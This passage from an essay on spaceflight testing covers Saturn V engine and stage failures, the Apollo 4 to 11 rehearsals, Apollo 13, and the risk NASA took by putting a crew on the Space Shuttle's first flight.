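Five F-1 engines powered the first stage, each with about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. In each engine, an injector with 6,300 small holes sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber. The most serious problem was combustion instability, in which the pressure in the chamber oscillates and the burning feeds the oscillation. Once this began in the early F-1s, it stopped only when the test crew cut off the propellants.

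On 28 June 1962, combustion instability destroyed an engine on the test stand. Marshall assembled a committee of specialists within three weeks, and Rocketdyne, which built the engine, set up its own Combustion Stability Committee in October. By the end of January 1963, the programme had lost two more engines. Von Braun wrote in November 1962 that nobody understood the combustion process well enough to give designers rules for avoiding instability, so the industry had to work almost entirely by trial and error.

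The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* reports 2,000 tests on 210 designs, which combined 14 injector layouts with 15 arrangements of baffles, the copper dividers on the injector's face. That is an average of fewer than ten tests per design. Ten stable firings would prove as little about an engine as ten successful flights would about a rocket, because a design that went unstable once in a hundred firings would probably pass all ten.

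So Rocketdyne's engineers caused the instability themselves by setting off a small bomb inside the chamber soon after the engine reached full thrust, then measured how long the oscillation took to die away. In early tests, instability that started by itself lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds. In the design that Marshall finally approved in January 1965, the disturbance from a bomb died out in less than 100 milliseconds. The most important changes included larger fuel holes, different angles for the jets and rearranged baffles.

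With the bombs, engineers did not have to wait for a rare event. They could measure how quickly an engine recovered from a bomb, and one that recovered quickly would probably also recover from smaller disturbances, whatever their cause. A few dozen firings with bombs were therefore much more informative than the same number of ordinary ones. The method could not explain why instability started. In 1967, the year the engine first flew, a Rocketdyne executive admitted that the causes of instability were "still not completely understood". It was still hard to predict decades later, according to *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993).

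The pumps that fed the F-1 engine broke down on the ground too. They failed eleven times during development, and nine of those failures involved an explosion. By the first launch, each F-1 had run for an average of 650 seconds on test stands, compared with the 150 seconds or so it needed to run in flight.

### The stage with little to spare

North American Aviation built the second stage, the S-II, in California. The Apollo spacecraft kept getting heavier, so NASA had to save weight elsewhere. Adding one kilogram of payload meant cutting 14 kilograms from the first stage but only four or five from the S-II. The third stage would have needed the smallest cut, but it was already in production. The engineers therefore thinned the S-II, which left it with less margin and made it much harder to weld.

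It broke on the ground three times:

- On 28 October 1964 the first complete bulkhead, the domed end of a tank, burst in a pressure test at less than the specified pressure. The fault was in a weld that someone had repaired by hand.
- On 29 September 1965 a whole test stage ruptured in a loading test. It failed at 144% of the limit load, the greatest load that engineers expect in service, so the design had some margin after all.
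- On 28 May 1966 another test stage blew apart in Mississippi, injuring five people. A crew checking for leaks had filled the hydrogen tank with helium, unaware that others had disconnected the pressure sensors and relief switches.

Human error caused the last accident, but investigators found tiny cracks near the break, and inspectors then found more in other S-IIs. Those stages needed lengthy repairs before they could fly.

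NASA had made these losses worse by cutting back the ground tests. In the spring of 1965, to recover lost time, it cancelled the S-II stage intended for vibration tests of the assembled rocket and decided to use the stage built for loading tests instead. When that stage broke in September, NASA reassigned the vibration tests to the stage that exploded the following May. It is hard to tell whether NASA would have foreseen the shaking on Apollo 6 with better vibration tests.

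Welding remained difficult. North American did not make a faultless weld between the upper bulkhead and the hydrogen tank until January 1968, two months after the first Saturn V flew.

### Apollo 4

All-up testing meant that the first launch had to wait for the most delayed stage. The first stage reached Florida in September 1966, but the second stage, the S-II, arrived only in January 1967. In the meantime, the launch team stacked the rocket in the assembly building with a spool-shaped spacer in place of the S-II, according to Drew Ex Machina.

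The 456 tests of the assembled rocket took almost four months, according to The Space Review's *And then on launch day it worked*. In May 1967 the team took the rocket apart again because North American had found 80 flaws in the welds of a later S-II. Inspectors cleared the S-II in Florida. A full countdown rehearsal began on 27 September. The launch director, Rocco Petrone, had allowed six days for it, but it took seventeen. Computers failed, cable connections shorted in the damp air, and the crew had to drain half a million gallons of propellant from the first stage.

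The real countdown went smoothly, and Apollo 4 took off one second after 7 a.m. on 9 November 1967. Four arms held the rocket down until its computer confirmed that all five engines were at full thrust, so the launch included a last ground test. The first stage separated within 1.2 seconds of the predicted time, and the second shut down about 3.5 seconds late. After two orbits the third stage restarted, even though its helium pressure was lower than planned. The spacecraft then entered the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon and came down safely.

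The flight was close to the second standard of success, a flight that goes as predicted. The third stage and the guidance unit had already flown three times on a smaller rocket, the Saturn IB, but the first two stages had never flown. Von Braun told Rudolph in the control room that he had not believed such a flawless flight was possible on the first try.

The data did contain a warning. Late in the first stage's burn, the rocket had shaken slightly along its length, about five times a second.

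### Apollo 6

On the second flight, on 4 April 1968, the same shaking was much stronger. Engineers call it pogo, after the pogo stick. Instruments in the spacecraft recorded up to 0.6 g in each direction, more than twice the limit for astronauts on the earlier Gemini flights.

The second stage then burned normally for about four and a half minutes before one of its five engines lost thrust and shut down. Another stopped within a second. The guidance computer steered a new course on the remaining three, and the third stage reached a lopsided orbit but failed to restart when controllers commanded it to. They used the spacecraft's own engine to salvage part of the re-entry test.

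Von Braun said that a crew would have come home safely, but added, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon."

### Finding the faults on the ground

The upper stages had burned up or fallen into the sea, so the investigators had only the radioed measurements. Thermometers in the tail of the second stage showed a flow of cold gas starting 70 seconds after launch. The gas could only be leaking hydrogen, and it came from the top of the engine that failed first. Just before that engine stopped, hot gas burst out in the same place. The investigators concluded that a thin fuel line to the igniter had cracked and then broken. The third stage's engine showed the same pattern.

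The other lost engine had nothing wrong with it. When the first one failed, an automatic system sent signals to close its fuel and oxygen valves, but a mistake in the circuit sent the oxygen valve's signal to the engine beside it, which shut down too.

To learn why the igniter lines broke, the engineers tested more of them at higher pressures, flow rates and vibration levels than any flight would produce. Each line had two flexible sections, called bellows, under a cover of metal braid. The flow of hydrogen made the bellows buzz, but none of the lines broke. Finally, Rocketdyne's technicians put eight lines in a vacuum chamber and pumped liquid hydrogen through them, and all eight broke within 100 seconds.

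In the earlier tests, the liquid hydrogen in the lines was so cold that air liquefied under the braid and damped the vibration. In space there was no air, so the bellows vibrated until they failed. The engineers had made every test condition harsher than flight except for the presence of air. They replaced the bellows with simple bends in the pipe.

This fault could easily have stayed hidden on the first flight. Each Saturn V had six of these engines, called J-2s, and igniter lines failed on two of the twelve that flew on Apollo 4 and Apollo 6. If about one engine in six would fail this way, and both rockets had similar lines, about a third of flights would have no such failure.

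Pogo came from an interaction between parts that worked properly by themselves. The engines naturally pulsed about 5.5 times a second. The rocket's natural frequency of vibration changed as it burned propellant, and peaked at about 5.25 times a second some 125 seconds into the flight. Because the two frequencies were so close, the pulses and vibrations reinforced each other. The engineers let helium into part of a valve in each engine's oxygen line, where the gas acted as a shock absorber. Test firings in Mississippi in August 1968 showed that both this change and the new igniter lines worked.

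### What replaced the missing flights

By Mueller's rule, the third Saturn V should not have carried a crew, because one of the first two flights had largely failed. One success and one failure give a 95% lower bound of about 2.5% on the chance of a successful flight. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre in Houston, had argued even before Apollo 4 for a third flight without a crew. But Mueller and his colleagues reviewed each fault, its repair and the test results in September 1968, and he recommended putting astronauts on the next rocket, which launched Apollo 8.

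The failures on Apollo 6 would have counted much more heavily against all-up testing if nobody had been able to explain them. All eight igniter lines tested in a vacuum failed in the same place, which gave good reason to blame the lines, and a line without bellows could not fail in that way. The explanation of pogo was also good, because the frequencies matched when the shaking occurred. Neither explanation could rule out another fault that had not yet appeared. Grau was uneasy enough to ask for another complete check of the rocket, and his staff found many small mistakes.

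All-up testing mainly moved testing from flight to the ground. The designers had no adequate theory of combustion in the F-1, and they learned how strong the S-II was partly by breaking it. Theory was more useful for connecting the tests. The engineers needed it, for example, to simulate the guidance of a complete flight, to decide which forces a stage should withstand on the test stand, and to judge whether a ground test resembled flight closely enough. They got this last judgment wrong for the igniter lines.

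Flying one stage at a time might have exposed the problem with the igniter lines sooner, but only once an upper stage was live. Mueller's objection to dead-end tests was right for pogo, because a shorter rocket with dummy stages would have vibrated at different frequencies. The test stand in Mississippi had a similar weakness, since a single stage bolted to the ground cannot vibrate like a whole rocket in flight. Engineers fired a modified first stage there once more on 18 December 1968. The first complete Saturn V to test the fix for pogo flew three days later, with three astronauts on board.

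## Rehearsing all but the last step: Apollo 7 to Apollo 10

The three astronauts on that Saturn V, the crew of Apollo 8, orbited the Moon and came home without landing on it. Two more crews flew rehearsals before Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969. Their flight, Apollo 11, is probably the best-known case of people getting a hard thing right the first time, but it was the fifth crewed flight of the command and service modules and the third of the lunar module, according to NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Report* (1971). Only the final descent, the landing, the work on the surface and the ascent were new.

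The command module carried three astronauts, and the service module behind it held the main engine and most of the supplies. Two of the astronauts went down to the Moon in the lunar module, which had two stages. The lower stage had a descent engine for landing. The upper stage had its own ascent engine and carried them back to lunar orbit, leaving the lower stage on the surface.

### The lettered missions

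*The Apollo flights* describes how Owen Maynard, a NASA spacecraft engineer, divided the route to the Moon into a series of missions named by letter. Missions A and B carried no crew. A, flown as Apollo 4 and Apollo 6, tested the Saturn V and re-entry, and B tested the lunar module. C put a crew in the command module in Earth orbit, and D added the lunar module. E would have repeated D farther from Earth, but NASA skipped it. F was a full rehearsal in lunar orbit, and G was the landing.

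George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, explains in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that each flight was meant to add as much new experience as possible without demanding more than the equipment or the people could absorb. A step could also be too small, because every crewed flight put lives at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that any flight to the Moon has a 2% chance of killing its crew, whatever else the crew attempts. Another rehearsal would then save lives only if it reduced the risks of the later flights by a total of more than 2 percentage points.

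| Flight | What it proved | What it left unproved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5 (B), January 1968, no crew | Both lunar module engines in space; separating the stages in an emergency | A landing-length firing of the descent engine; flight with a crew | Descent engine stopped after 4 of 38 seconds |
| Apollo 7 (C), October 1968 | Command and service modules with a crew, for 11 days | The docking system; flight beyond Earth orbit | 22 anomalies, no significant malfunction |
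| Apollo 8, December 1968 | A crew on the Saturn V; the trip to lunar orbit and back | Everything involving the lunar module with a crew | 8 anomalies |
| Apollo 9 (D), March 1969 | Lunar module with a crew; rendezvous and docking; the lunar spacesuit | The lunar module in deep space; two spacecraft working around the Moon | 26 anomalies, 12 of them in the lunar module |
| Apollo 10 (F), May 1969 | Rendezvous and communications with both spacecraft at the Moon | Final descent, landing, surface work and ascent | 38 anomalies, including an unsteady fuel-cell temperature |

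The counts come from Low, who took the large number of anomalies on successful flights as evidence that the design could tolerate faults. But the last rehearsal had the most anomalies, so there were probably still faults to find.

Apollo 5 was useful even though its first engine firing failed. As planned, the descent engine started with less than normal pressure in its tanks, so its thrust did not build up as the guidance program required, and the computer shut it down. NASA's *Apollo 5 Mission Report* (1968) attributes the shutdown to "incomplete systems coordination", since the engine and the computer had both worked properly. Controllers switched to an alternate plan, firing the descent engine twice more and separating the stages with the ascent engine firing, as a crew would to abandon a landing. This meant giving up a 734-second firing that would have simulated a real descent.

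Finding a fault helped only if engineers could understand it before the next launch, which was usually about six weeks away. On Apollo 10 the temperature of a fuel cell, which supplied electricity, began to swing. The swings did no harm, but nobody could be sure they would stay small. Engineers analysed the system, ran a complete fuel cell on the ground, and found that a small disturbance could start the swings when the power was high and the temperature low, but that they could not keep growing. The engineers then wrote a procedure for stopping the swings.

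### Apollo 8 goes without a lunar module

The flight after Apollo 7 was originally meant to test the lunar module in Earth orbit. But in August 1968 the lunar module was behind schedule, and the first one meant for a crew had problems during checks at the launch site. The command and service modules had tested well. Data from the uncrewed Lunar Orbiter probes had also shown that navigation around the Moon would be harder to compute than expected. NASA therefore decided to send Apollo 8 into lunar orbit with only the command and service modules. The decision was tentative until Apollo 7 succeeded in October, since no crew had yet flown an Apollo spacecraft.

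Sending Apollo 8 to lunar orbit without the lunar module, which wasn't ready, gave NASA early practice at the hardest part of the navigation. It also left the crew without a backup engine. The lunar module's descent engine could bring a crew home from any point on the way to the Moon, according to NASA's *Hybrid mission effects on the Apollo 11 LOI Abort Plan* (1969). Apollo 8 had only the service module's main engine, and the crew would have been stranded if it had failed in lunar orbit.

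After Apollo 9, NASA considered going straight to a landing. Low and his colleagues decided that too much was still unknown, including how the lunar module would behave in deep space and whether two spacecraft could meet in lunar orbit. Apollo 10 tested both and flew the lunar module to within about nine miles of the surface. Its crew took many of the risks of a landing flight without landing, but this let the Apollo 11 crew concentrate on the few tasks that remained.

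### Keeping a way back

At most stages of the flight the crew could still turn back:

- **Leaving Earth.** NASA's *Apollo 10 Operational Abort Plan* (1969) has separate procedures for aborts 10 minutes and 90 minutes into this phase, and for aborts during the coast to the Moon.
- **Coasting to the Moon.** Apollo 11 set out on a free-return trajectory, a path that would loop around the Moon and back to Earth if the main engine never fired again.
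- **Entering lunar orbit.** The free return was lost as soon as the main engine began to slow the spacecraft. The lunar module's engine could cover an early shutdown during some of this burn, but there was a gap in which it could not have supplied enough speed to get home.
- **Descending.** The crew could drop the lower stage and fire the ascent engine at any time until they committed themselves to touching down.

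These options restricted the missions. A NASA study found that a spacecraft on a free-return trajectory could barely deliver a lunar module to the required orbit, and only for a limited region of the Moon.

Planners also wrote rules for when to use each option. If the rendezvous radar failed before the two spacecraft separated, the spacecraft were to stay docked. If it failed afterwards, the mission could continue, because the crew would have to find the command module without radar whether they landed or not. *To Land on the Moon* records 41 planning meetings on how the crew would carry out the landing mission.

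### The ascent

Nobody could rehearse a launch from the Moon without landing there first. The ascent engine had no backup, as Bennett (1972) explains in *Apollo Experience Report*. If it failed in the last 30 seconds of a burn lasting more than seven minutes, the small steering thrusters could take the crew the rest of the way to orbit. If it failed earlier, the two astronauts would not reach orbit, and nobody could rescue them.

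The engine had already fired for 350 seconds at a stretch on Apollo 5, and NASA had run 153 minutes of ascent-stage propulsion tests on full-scale hardware, about as much running time as 21 lunar ascents. By the arithmetic used earlier for Saturn V flights, even 21 complete ascents without a failure would give a lower bound of only 87% on the engine's reliability.

The designers therefore relied heavily on simplicity. The engine ran at one fixed thrust and could not swivel. Its propellants ignited on contact, so it needed no ignition system. The guidance system was more complicated, but it had a backup, a second computer with its own sensors that could steer the ascent if the main system failed.

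The ascent went almost exactly as predicted. The engine burned for 7 minutes 15 seconds, three seconds less than planned, and left about 250 pounds of usable propellant, compared with the roughly 200 pounds planners had expected if nothing went wrong. The rendezvous that followed was like Apollo 10's. Astronauts had been practising rendezvous since 1965. That year, the Gemini 4 crew gave up after several attempts because speeding up to catch their target raised their orbit and made them fall behind, as Air & Space Magazine describes.

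### What surprised the crew of Apollo 11

The landing went less smoothly. About five minutes into the twelve-minute descent, the first of five alarms showed that the computer was falling behind with its work. The rendezvous radar was sending it a stream of useless signals because of a badly defined electrical connection. These signals took up about 13% of the computer's time, according to the programmer Don Eyles in a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Various Apollo stuff*.

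Discover's *Apollo 11's 1202 Alarm Explained* reports that the designers intended the computer never to fill up. They still programmed it to do the most important tasks first if it did, so it kept steering. Flight controllers could check its results against the backup guidance system and tracking from Earth, and they told the crew to continue. Low thought a team with less simulation practice might have called off the landing.

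The lunar module was also about three nautical miles farther along its path than its computer calculated. The forecast of its position had left out small pushes from the thrusters and venting gas, which added up during the coast. Controllers noticed the effect on the measured speed early in the descent and saw that it was within their limits. The planners had calculated a 99% probability that the module would land within 3.6 nautical miles of the target along its path, so the error was large but within what they had allowed for.

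The automatic system was taking the crew towards a rocky area around a large crater, so Armstrong took manual control at about 410 feet and landed roughly 1,100 feet beyond the point where the system would have put him. Planners had allowed for two minutes of flying below 500 feet, plus a margin of 301 pounds of propellant, enough for another 32 seconds. He used 2 minutes 28 seconds. Some allowances for other problems went unused, so he touched down with 40 to 50 seconds of propellant left. According to Science Focus' *Apollo 11 Space Mission*, in most of his simulations he had landed by that stage with plenty of propellant to spare.

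The surprises made each other worse. Bennett thinks the crew should have been able to spot the rough ground and steer around it efficiently, but the alarms kept Armstrong from studying the view until late in the descent. A fault in the radar's wiring thus helped use up the fuel margin. Planners who allowed for each problem separately could easily have missed this interaction.

Apollo 11 was then a rehearsal for Apollo 12. NASA changed the guidance program so that the crew could use position data from the ground to correct the landing target during descent. Apollo 12 made the first pinpoint landing, near an uncrewed probe that had landed earlier.

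### How closely a rehearsal has to match

A rehearsal leaves fewer new things for the final attempt, but only for the conditions it reproduces. Apollo 9 could test whether the lunar module's systems worked with a crew on board, but not how it would navigate around the Moon. The astronauts practised landing in a flying trainer whose jet engine supported five-sixths of its weight. This simulated the Moon's gravity, but the trainer did not simulate an overloaded computer.

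Low's team tried to keep the conditions alike by controlling changes. They assumed that any change, however simple, would invalidate all earlier test and flight experience. Between June 1967 and July 1969 their board considered 1,697 changes, including a small piece of plastic in an astronaut's pen. It approved 1,341 of them, mostly because other panels had already weeded out the less important ones. So even with these controls, each flight was only roughly the same as the one before.

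Each flight also used newly built hardware, and even a well-designed part can be badly made. NASA shook and heated individual components before installing them. About 5% failed the vibration tests and 10% failed the heat tests, although all had otherwise been ready to install.

### Apollo 13

In April 1970, an oxygen tank burst in Apollo 13's service module on the way to what should have been the third Moon landing. The tank had passed its acceptance tests at the factory in 1967. Workers later installed it in the service module for Apollo 10, then took it out for modifications and let its shelf drop about two inches. *Moonport*, a NASA history, says engineers retested the shelf afterwards, but without the extremely cold liquid oxygen the tank would hold in flight.

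In a countdown rehearsal in March 1970, the oxygen tank filled normally but would not empty, as Popular Science's *The Recipe for Apollo 13's Disaster* recounts. The launch crew boiled the oxygen off with the tank's heaters, which ran for eight hours at 65 volts. The heaters' safety switches were supposed to open if the tank got too hot, but they were designed for 28 volts and probably welded shut. The temperature inside may have passed 1,000°F, but the gauge read no higher than 80°F, so nobody noticed. The heat ruined the insulation on the wires to the tank's fans, and in flight the oxygen caught fire.

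The switches had survived earlier tests at 65 volts because they normally stayed cool and closed. Nobody had tested whether they could open at that voltage, and they had not needed to until the tank would not empty. Earlier tanks of the same type presumably had the same weakness, so their successful flights were not evidence against it. The rehearsal in March revealed a problem with the tank, but the improvised remedy caused the fatal damage. Under Low's own rule about changes, the untried procedure should have voided the tank's earlier test results.

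The Apollo 13 crew survived the bursting of an oxygen tank because they still had the lunar module, which supplied them with oxygen and an engine. If the same tank had burst on Apollo 8, which flew without a lunar module, its crew would almost certainly have died.

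## Deciding to put a crew on the first flight: STS-1

The Space Shuttle carried a crew, John Young and Robert Crippen, on its first launch on 12 April 1981. By contrast, NASA had launched the Saturn V twice without a crew before using it to fly the Apollo 8 astronauts. NASA's *Space Shuttle Mission STS-1 Press Kit* (1981) notes that no earlier American space vehicle had carried a crew on its first flight. Young and Crippen were also the first astronauts to ride on solid rocket boosters, which nobody can switch off after ignition.

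The crew sat in the orbiter, a winged spacecraft about the length of a small airliner, with three main engines in its tail. A large external tank fed the engines, and two solid boosters supplied most of the thrust at launch. The orbiter reentered the atmosphere belly first and glided down without power, so it had only one chance to land.

### Why NASA chose a crew

NASA decided on a crewed first flight at the start of full development in 1972, according to Young, Underwood and colleagues, in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*. (James Young, the lead author, was a NASA aerodynamicist, not the astronaut.)

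Test pilots usually fly a new aircraft gently at first, then a little faster and higher each time. Young and colleagues explain that the Shuttle could not be tested this way, because once launched it had to go through the whole mission from ascent to landing. That is a good reason to make the first flight a complete one, but not a reason to put a crew on board. If anything, it favours flying without a crew, since they could not return to gentler flight if something went wrong, as a test pilot can.

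The better arguments for a crew came from the orbiter's design. Computers could fly the re-entry, but NASA planned for the astronauts to land the first flight by hand, and only they could lower the wheels. An uncrewed flight would have needed equipment that NASA did not otherwise want, much like the dead-end testing that George Mueller had objected to on the Saturn V. A crew could also deal with some faults on the spot. The cargo bay doors had to open in orbit to let heat escape and close again before re-entry. On the third flight, one door would not latch after 23 hours in the cold. The astronauts turned the bay towards the Sun for 15 minutes, then rolled the orbiter slowly to even out its temperature, and the door closed. Controllers on Earth could perhaps have commanded the same manoeuvres, but a jammed latch might have needed someone to go outside.

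The main argument against a crew was that so much was new. No winged craft had flown all the way from orbital speed to a runway landing. The comparison with test pilots also made the Shuttle look safer than it was. Joe Sutter, a former Boeing design chief who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, pointed out that a jetliner has a backup for almost every part. On the Shuttle, he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, the failure of any one of several hundred parts could destroy the vehicle.

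The astronauts did not accept every risk. Some people at NASA wanted the first mission to be a short flight to test an emergency return to Florida. John Young refused, comparing the idea to Russian roulette, and NASA made it an orbital flight instead.

### What stood in for an uncrewed flight

NASA relied on partial tests and on ways of escape. Each left something out.

| Substitute | How much of it | What it could not reproduce or cover |
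|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnels | About 46,000 hours, with 101 models | The very hot air of re-entry; exhaust that goes on burning behind the rockets |
| Glides of the orbiter Enterprise, 1977 | Five crewed flights from the back of a Boeing 747 | Launch, heat and high speed |
| Main-engine firings | Over 100,000 seconds on test stands; 20 seconds on the launch pad | Engines and boosters working together in flight |
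| Pull tests of the heat-protection tiles | Thousands of the more than 30,000 tiles | Shaking, airflow and heat all at once |
| Ejection seats | One for each astronaut | Escape at great height or speed |
| Emergency landings | Sites in Florida, overseas, and in New Mexico after one orbit | A booster failing while it burned |

A hundred thousand seconds of engine testing is roughly the running time of 65 launches, each using three main engines for about eight and a half minutes. But NASA accumulated that time on many engines while the design was still changing, so it was much weaker evidence than 65 successful ascents would have been.

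The ejection seats and emergency landings did not fully protect the crew early in the flight. The boosters burned for two minutes and 12 seconds, and the crew could not turn back until they separated. Before then, the crew could only eject, possibly into the boosters' exhaust.

NASA also made the flight as gentle as it could. Columbia carried no cargo except instruments. The pressure of the air on the vehicle during ascent peaked at 607 pounds per square foot, about three quarters of the operational limit of 819. NASA raised that peak on each of the next three flights. For the first flight, NASA left out the manoeuvres that later crews flew to measure how the orbiter handled.

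### Forecasting the error as well as the flight

There would be no gradual series of flights, so the aerodynamicists had to estimate how wrong their forecasts might be, and they calculated two sets of possible errors.

The first set, which the team called tolerances, came from repeating the same measurement in different wind tunnels with different models. The results never agreed exactly, and the team took this scatter as the least error they could expect. The second set, called variations, was meant to cover the largest errors likely on the first flight. To estimate these, the team compared wind-tunnel predictions for similar aircraft with how those aircraft had flown. They had such data only up to about Mach 3, or three times the speed of sound, but the orbiter would enter the atmosphere at about Mach 27. For most of the higher speeds, they multiplied the tolerances by a safety factor,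 usually 1.5.

Scatter between tunnels reveals errors that differ from one tunnel to the next, but not an error that all the tunnels share. These tunnels shared an error because none of them could reproduce the chemistry of the air around a spacecraft returning from orbit.

The engineers then ran flight simulations with many combinations of these errors, and chose the orbiter's balance and control settings to leave as much margin as possible. This work depended on someone having measured the right things. In January 1980, researchers at NASA's Langley centre found during an unrelated experiment that the orbiter's stability at Mach 6 was very different from the official forecast. The difference arose in sideslip, when the nose points slightly to one side of the direction of flight. Earlier tests had mostly varied the sideslip angle in steps of two degrees, and never less than one, but in some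 conditions the forces changed sharply after half a degree.

With a little over a year left before launch, NASA ran more wind-tunnel tests and put the results into a simulator. The simulations showed that the orbiter could go out of control if it reversed a turn near Mach 6 with unfavourable winds and other errors, so the planners moved the turn. The 46,000 hours of testing had left a potentially fatal gap that NASA found partly by accident, and there may have been others that nobody found.

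### Where the flight differed from the forecast

Columbia landed safely on 14 April after 54 hours. Most of the aerodynamic forecasts were good, and Young and colleagues judged that the orbiter's stability and control had been predicted better than those of most other aircraft.

| Quantity | Forecast | Flight | What protected Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure wave at booster ignition | 1 (relative scale) | Up to 4 near the pad | Luck |
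| Body flap angle early in re-entry | About 8 degrees | About 16 degrees | Margin in the flap's travel |
| Sideslip in the first turn of re-entry | About 1 degree | Up to 4 degrees | Margin in the control system |
| Tiles lost | None intended | 16 | Earlier tests and repairs |
| Height at booster separation | As planned | 10,457 feet too high | Guidance that could correct it |
| Touchdown point | As planned | About 3,000 feet too far | A very long landing area |

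Before the flight, NASA had no full-scale measurement of the pressure wave from booster ignition that bent the body flap. It had fired boosters at a test range in Utah, but never under a Shuttle on the launch pad, because firing them there would have launched it. The 20-second firing on the pad used only the main engines. NASA reported in its review of the four test flights that the wave was up to four times as strong as predicted in the parts of the vehicle nearest the pad. For the first flight, engineers had poured water into the trenches below the vehicle to absorb the noise. For the second, they sprayed water directly into the boosters' exhaust and laid troughs of water over the trench openings, which reduced the pressure to an acceptable level.

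Only the flap's unplanned strength saved it, not theory or a margin that anyone had chosen.

**The pitching moment.** The flap mattered again two days later. Air pressing on an orbiter tends to turn its nose up or down, and engineers describe this turning effect, or pitching moment, by a coefficient *C*:

*M* = *C* × *q* × *S* × *c*,

where *M* is the moment, *q* the pressure of the oncoming air, *S* the wing area and *c* the average width of the wing from front to back. According to Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, the true coefficient was about 0.03 more nose-up than the forecast. At 45 miles up and nearly Mach 24, that was very roughly 80,000 foot-pounds, as if something were pushing up on the nose with about half a ton. The air's push was centred some nine inches farther forward than expected.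 To hold the nose down, the flap moved to about 16 degrees, twice what the engineers had thought necessary.

The cause was the error that all the tunnels shared. Re-entry heats the air enough to break its molecules apart, which changes how the air responds to compression. So the pressure under the tail was lower in flight than in the tunnels, which made the nose rise. Brauckmann and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a tunnel filled with a heavy gas that behaves more like hot air. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap*, a 1994 paper, calculated the flap angle to within 10%.

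Theoretical calculations in 1974 had suggested that hot air would push the nose up. But the computer programs could not handle the orbiter's full shape, so the engineers did not trust them enough to change the forecast. Instead, they widened the allowance for error in the nose-up direction. The error in flight was in that direction, but it fell well outside their limits.

The flap could move a little over 22 degrees, so it still had room. If its effect stayed proportional, an error nearly twice as large would have used up all its travel. The elevons, the control surfaces on the wings, would then have had to supply the remaining correction, and at those speeds heating limited how far they could move. The flap's margin saved the re-entry, but only because the flap had survived the launch. Had the ignition wave damaged it, Columbia might have re-entered with a flap that could not move properly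 when it needed twice the expected movement.

When the crew opened the cargo doors, television cameras showed gaps on the pods that held the smaller engines, where the force of the ascent had shaken tiles loose. NASA already knew that the tiles were weakly bonded to the orbiter, and had strengthened those in all critical areas, along with every tile it fitted after October 1979. The missing tiles were older ones in less critical places. None of the strengthened tiles came off in any of the four test flights, so most of the credit for this belongs to the ground tests.

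They deserve less credit for the tiles that stayed on but came back damaged. Inspectors found hundreds of pits and gouges after each of the first two flights, and films showed ice or insulation falling from the external tank. NASA cleaned up the launch pad and removed some loose insulation from the boosters, but foam continued to fall from the tank. In January 2003 a piece of foam knocked a hole in Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

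Wind-tunnel models could not simulate exhaust that kept burning after it left the engines, so Columbia climbed too steeply at first. The guidance system corrected the path, and NASA's *STS-1 Symposium Presentation Material* (1981) reports that the orbiter was only 467 feet too high when the main engines shut down. Columbia had only one chance to land. It glided slightly better than predicted and stopped 15,046 feet past the start of the runway, on a dry lakebed in California where the extra distance did not matter. The concrete runway in Florida was only 15,000 feet long, though moderate braking would have stopped Columbia in 12,500 feet.

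### One chance in twelve

Thirty years later, NASA estimated how dangerous the early flights had been. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the Shuttle's probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of many separate failures. Her model included what NASA had learned from the whole programme, and she adjusted it to match the vehicle at each stage. The estimated chance of losing the crew on STS-1 was 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

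Other accounts put the figure nearer 1 in 10. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. According to that report, managers at the time believed the chance was 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. If the reconstructed figure for STS-1 is right, the managers underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 8,000.

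Formal estimates from the period also disagreed. In 1982 the consulting firm J. H. Wiggins, relying mainly on engineering judgement, put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. Both estimates came after the first flight, so neither could have influenced the decision to put a crew on it.

NASA had a reason to distrust such numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* recounts that a study for Apollo estimated the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home at less than 5%. Crews then did it six times in seven attempts. NASA preferred to make each part of the design reliable rather than calculate the overall odds, so its managers had no careful estimate of them.

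The reconstruction has its own bias, since the people who made it knew which dangers had turned out to be real. Benjamin and colleagues tried to allow for this by resetting the risks from falling debris and from the boosters to the low values of the programme's last years, as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened. This lowered the total risk to about 1 in 42, so about seven tenths of the reconstructed risk came from the two kinds of failure that later destroyed orbiters. NASA had known about both in some form before the accidents but had underestimated them, which Benjamin and colleagues attribute largely to overconfidence after successful flights.

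The flight record provides a rough check. The first 24 Shuttle flights returned their crews safely, and Challenger broke up on the 25th. If each flight had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%, which is unlikely but plausible. The true risk may have been somewhat lower than 1 in 12, but it was far higher than 1 in 100,000.

### Why the safe return settles so little

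STS-1's safe return was only weak evidence that the risk had been low. Suppose that before launch someone thought the chance of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1 in 12 or 1 in 1,000. The probability of a safe return was 92% under the first figure and 99.9% under the second, so after the flight that person should have raised their probability for the safer figure from 50% to only about 52%.

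The measurements were much better evidence than the landing. They showed that the ignition wave was four times too strong and that the error in the predicted pitching moment exceeded its stated limits. NASA acted on both quickly. But flying alone does not make a vehicle safer, and Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after an accident had forced a redesign. In the late 1990s, a change in how NASA applied foam to the external tank increased it by about 80%.

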